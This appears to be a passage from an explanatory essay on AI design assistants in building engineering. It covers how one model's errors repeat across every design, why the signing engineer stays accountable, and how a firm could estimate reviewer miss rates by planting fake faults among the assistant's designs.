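Human engineers make many of their mistakes independently. Suppose a thousand engineers each design one building, and each has a 1% chance of misreading a new clause in the fire code. About ten buildings will be wrong. Now suppose one AI model designs all thousand buildings, with a 1% chance that it misreads the clause in every one and a 99% chance that it misreads it in none. The expected number of wrong buildings is still ten, but a city can repair ten buildings much more easily than a thousand.

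Engineers also share mistakes when they use the same faulty handbook or program. A shared error in a model has one advantage, because whoever finds it can warn every user and the developer can correct it in one update, but this helps only if someone finds the error before the buildings are finished.

### What the engineer's signature requires

An engineer is responsible for each design, however well the assistant performs on average. A licensed engineer who signs an unsafe drawing cannot defend it by saying that the assistant's other 299 were fine. Pradas Gómez and colleagues take the same view of their agent, holding that the engineer delegates the execution but remains accountable for the result.

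Engineers already sign results they haven't worked out by hand, such as those from large structural simulations. But they know what the simulation program calculates and where its limits are, and it gives the same answer to the same input. An assistant that interprets a brief has no such fixed limits. The arrangement at GKN deals with part of this problem by leaving the calculations to verified programs, so the engineer can concentrate on whether the agent chose the right inputs and method.

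If assistants became much safer than engineers, insisting on a human check of every design might waste money and expertise. Showing that they were much safer would take thousands of trials for the rarest failures, and comparable figures for engineers. Until then, the safety of a signed design depends on how well the reviewer catches the assistant's mistakes, which a firm can measure. Pradas Gómez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from airport security, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images to keep screeners alert. An engineering firm could plant 20 faults among the assistant's designs over a year and remove any that the reviewer missed before the designs went out. If the reviewer found 12 of the 20, the best estimate would be that review misses 40% of faults. If the assistant made a serious mistake in 5% of its designs, about 2% of all its designs would then be signed and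 sent out with a serious mistake.
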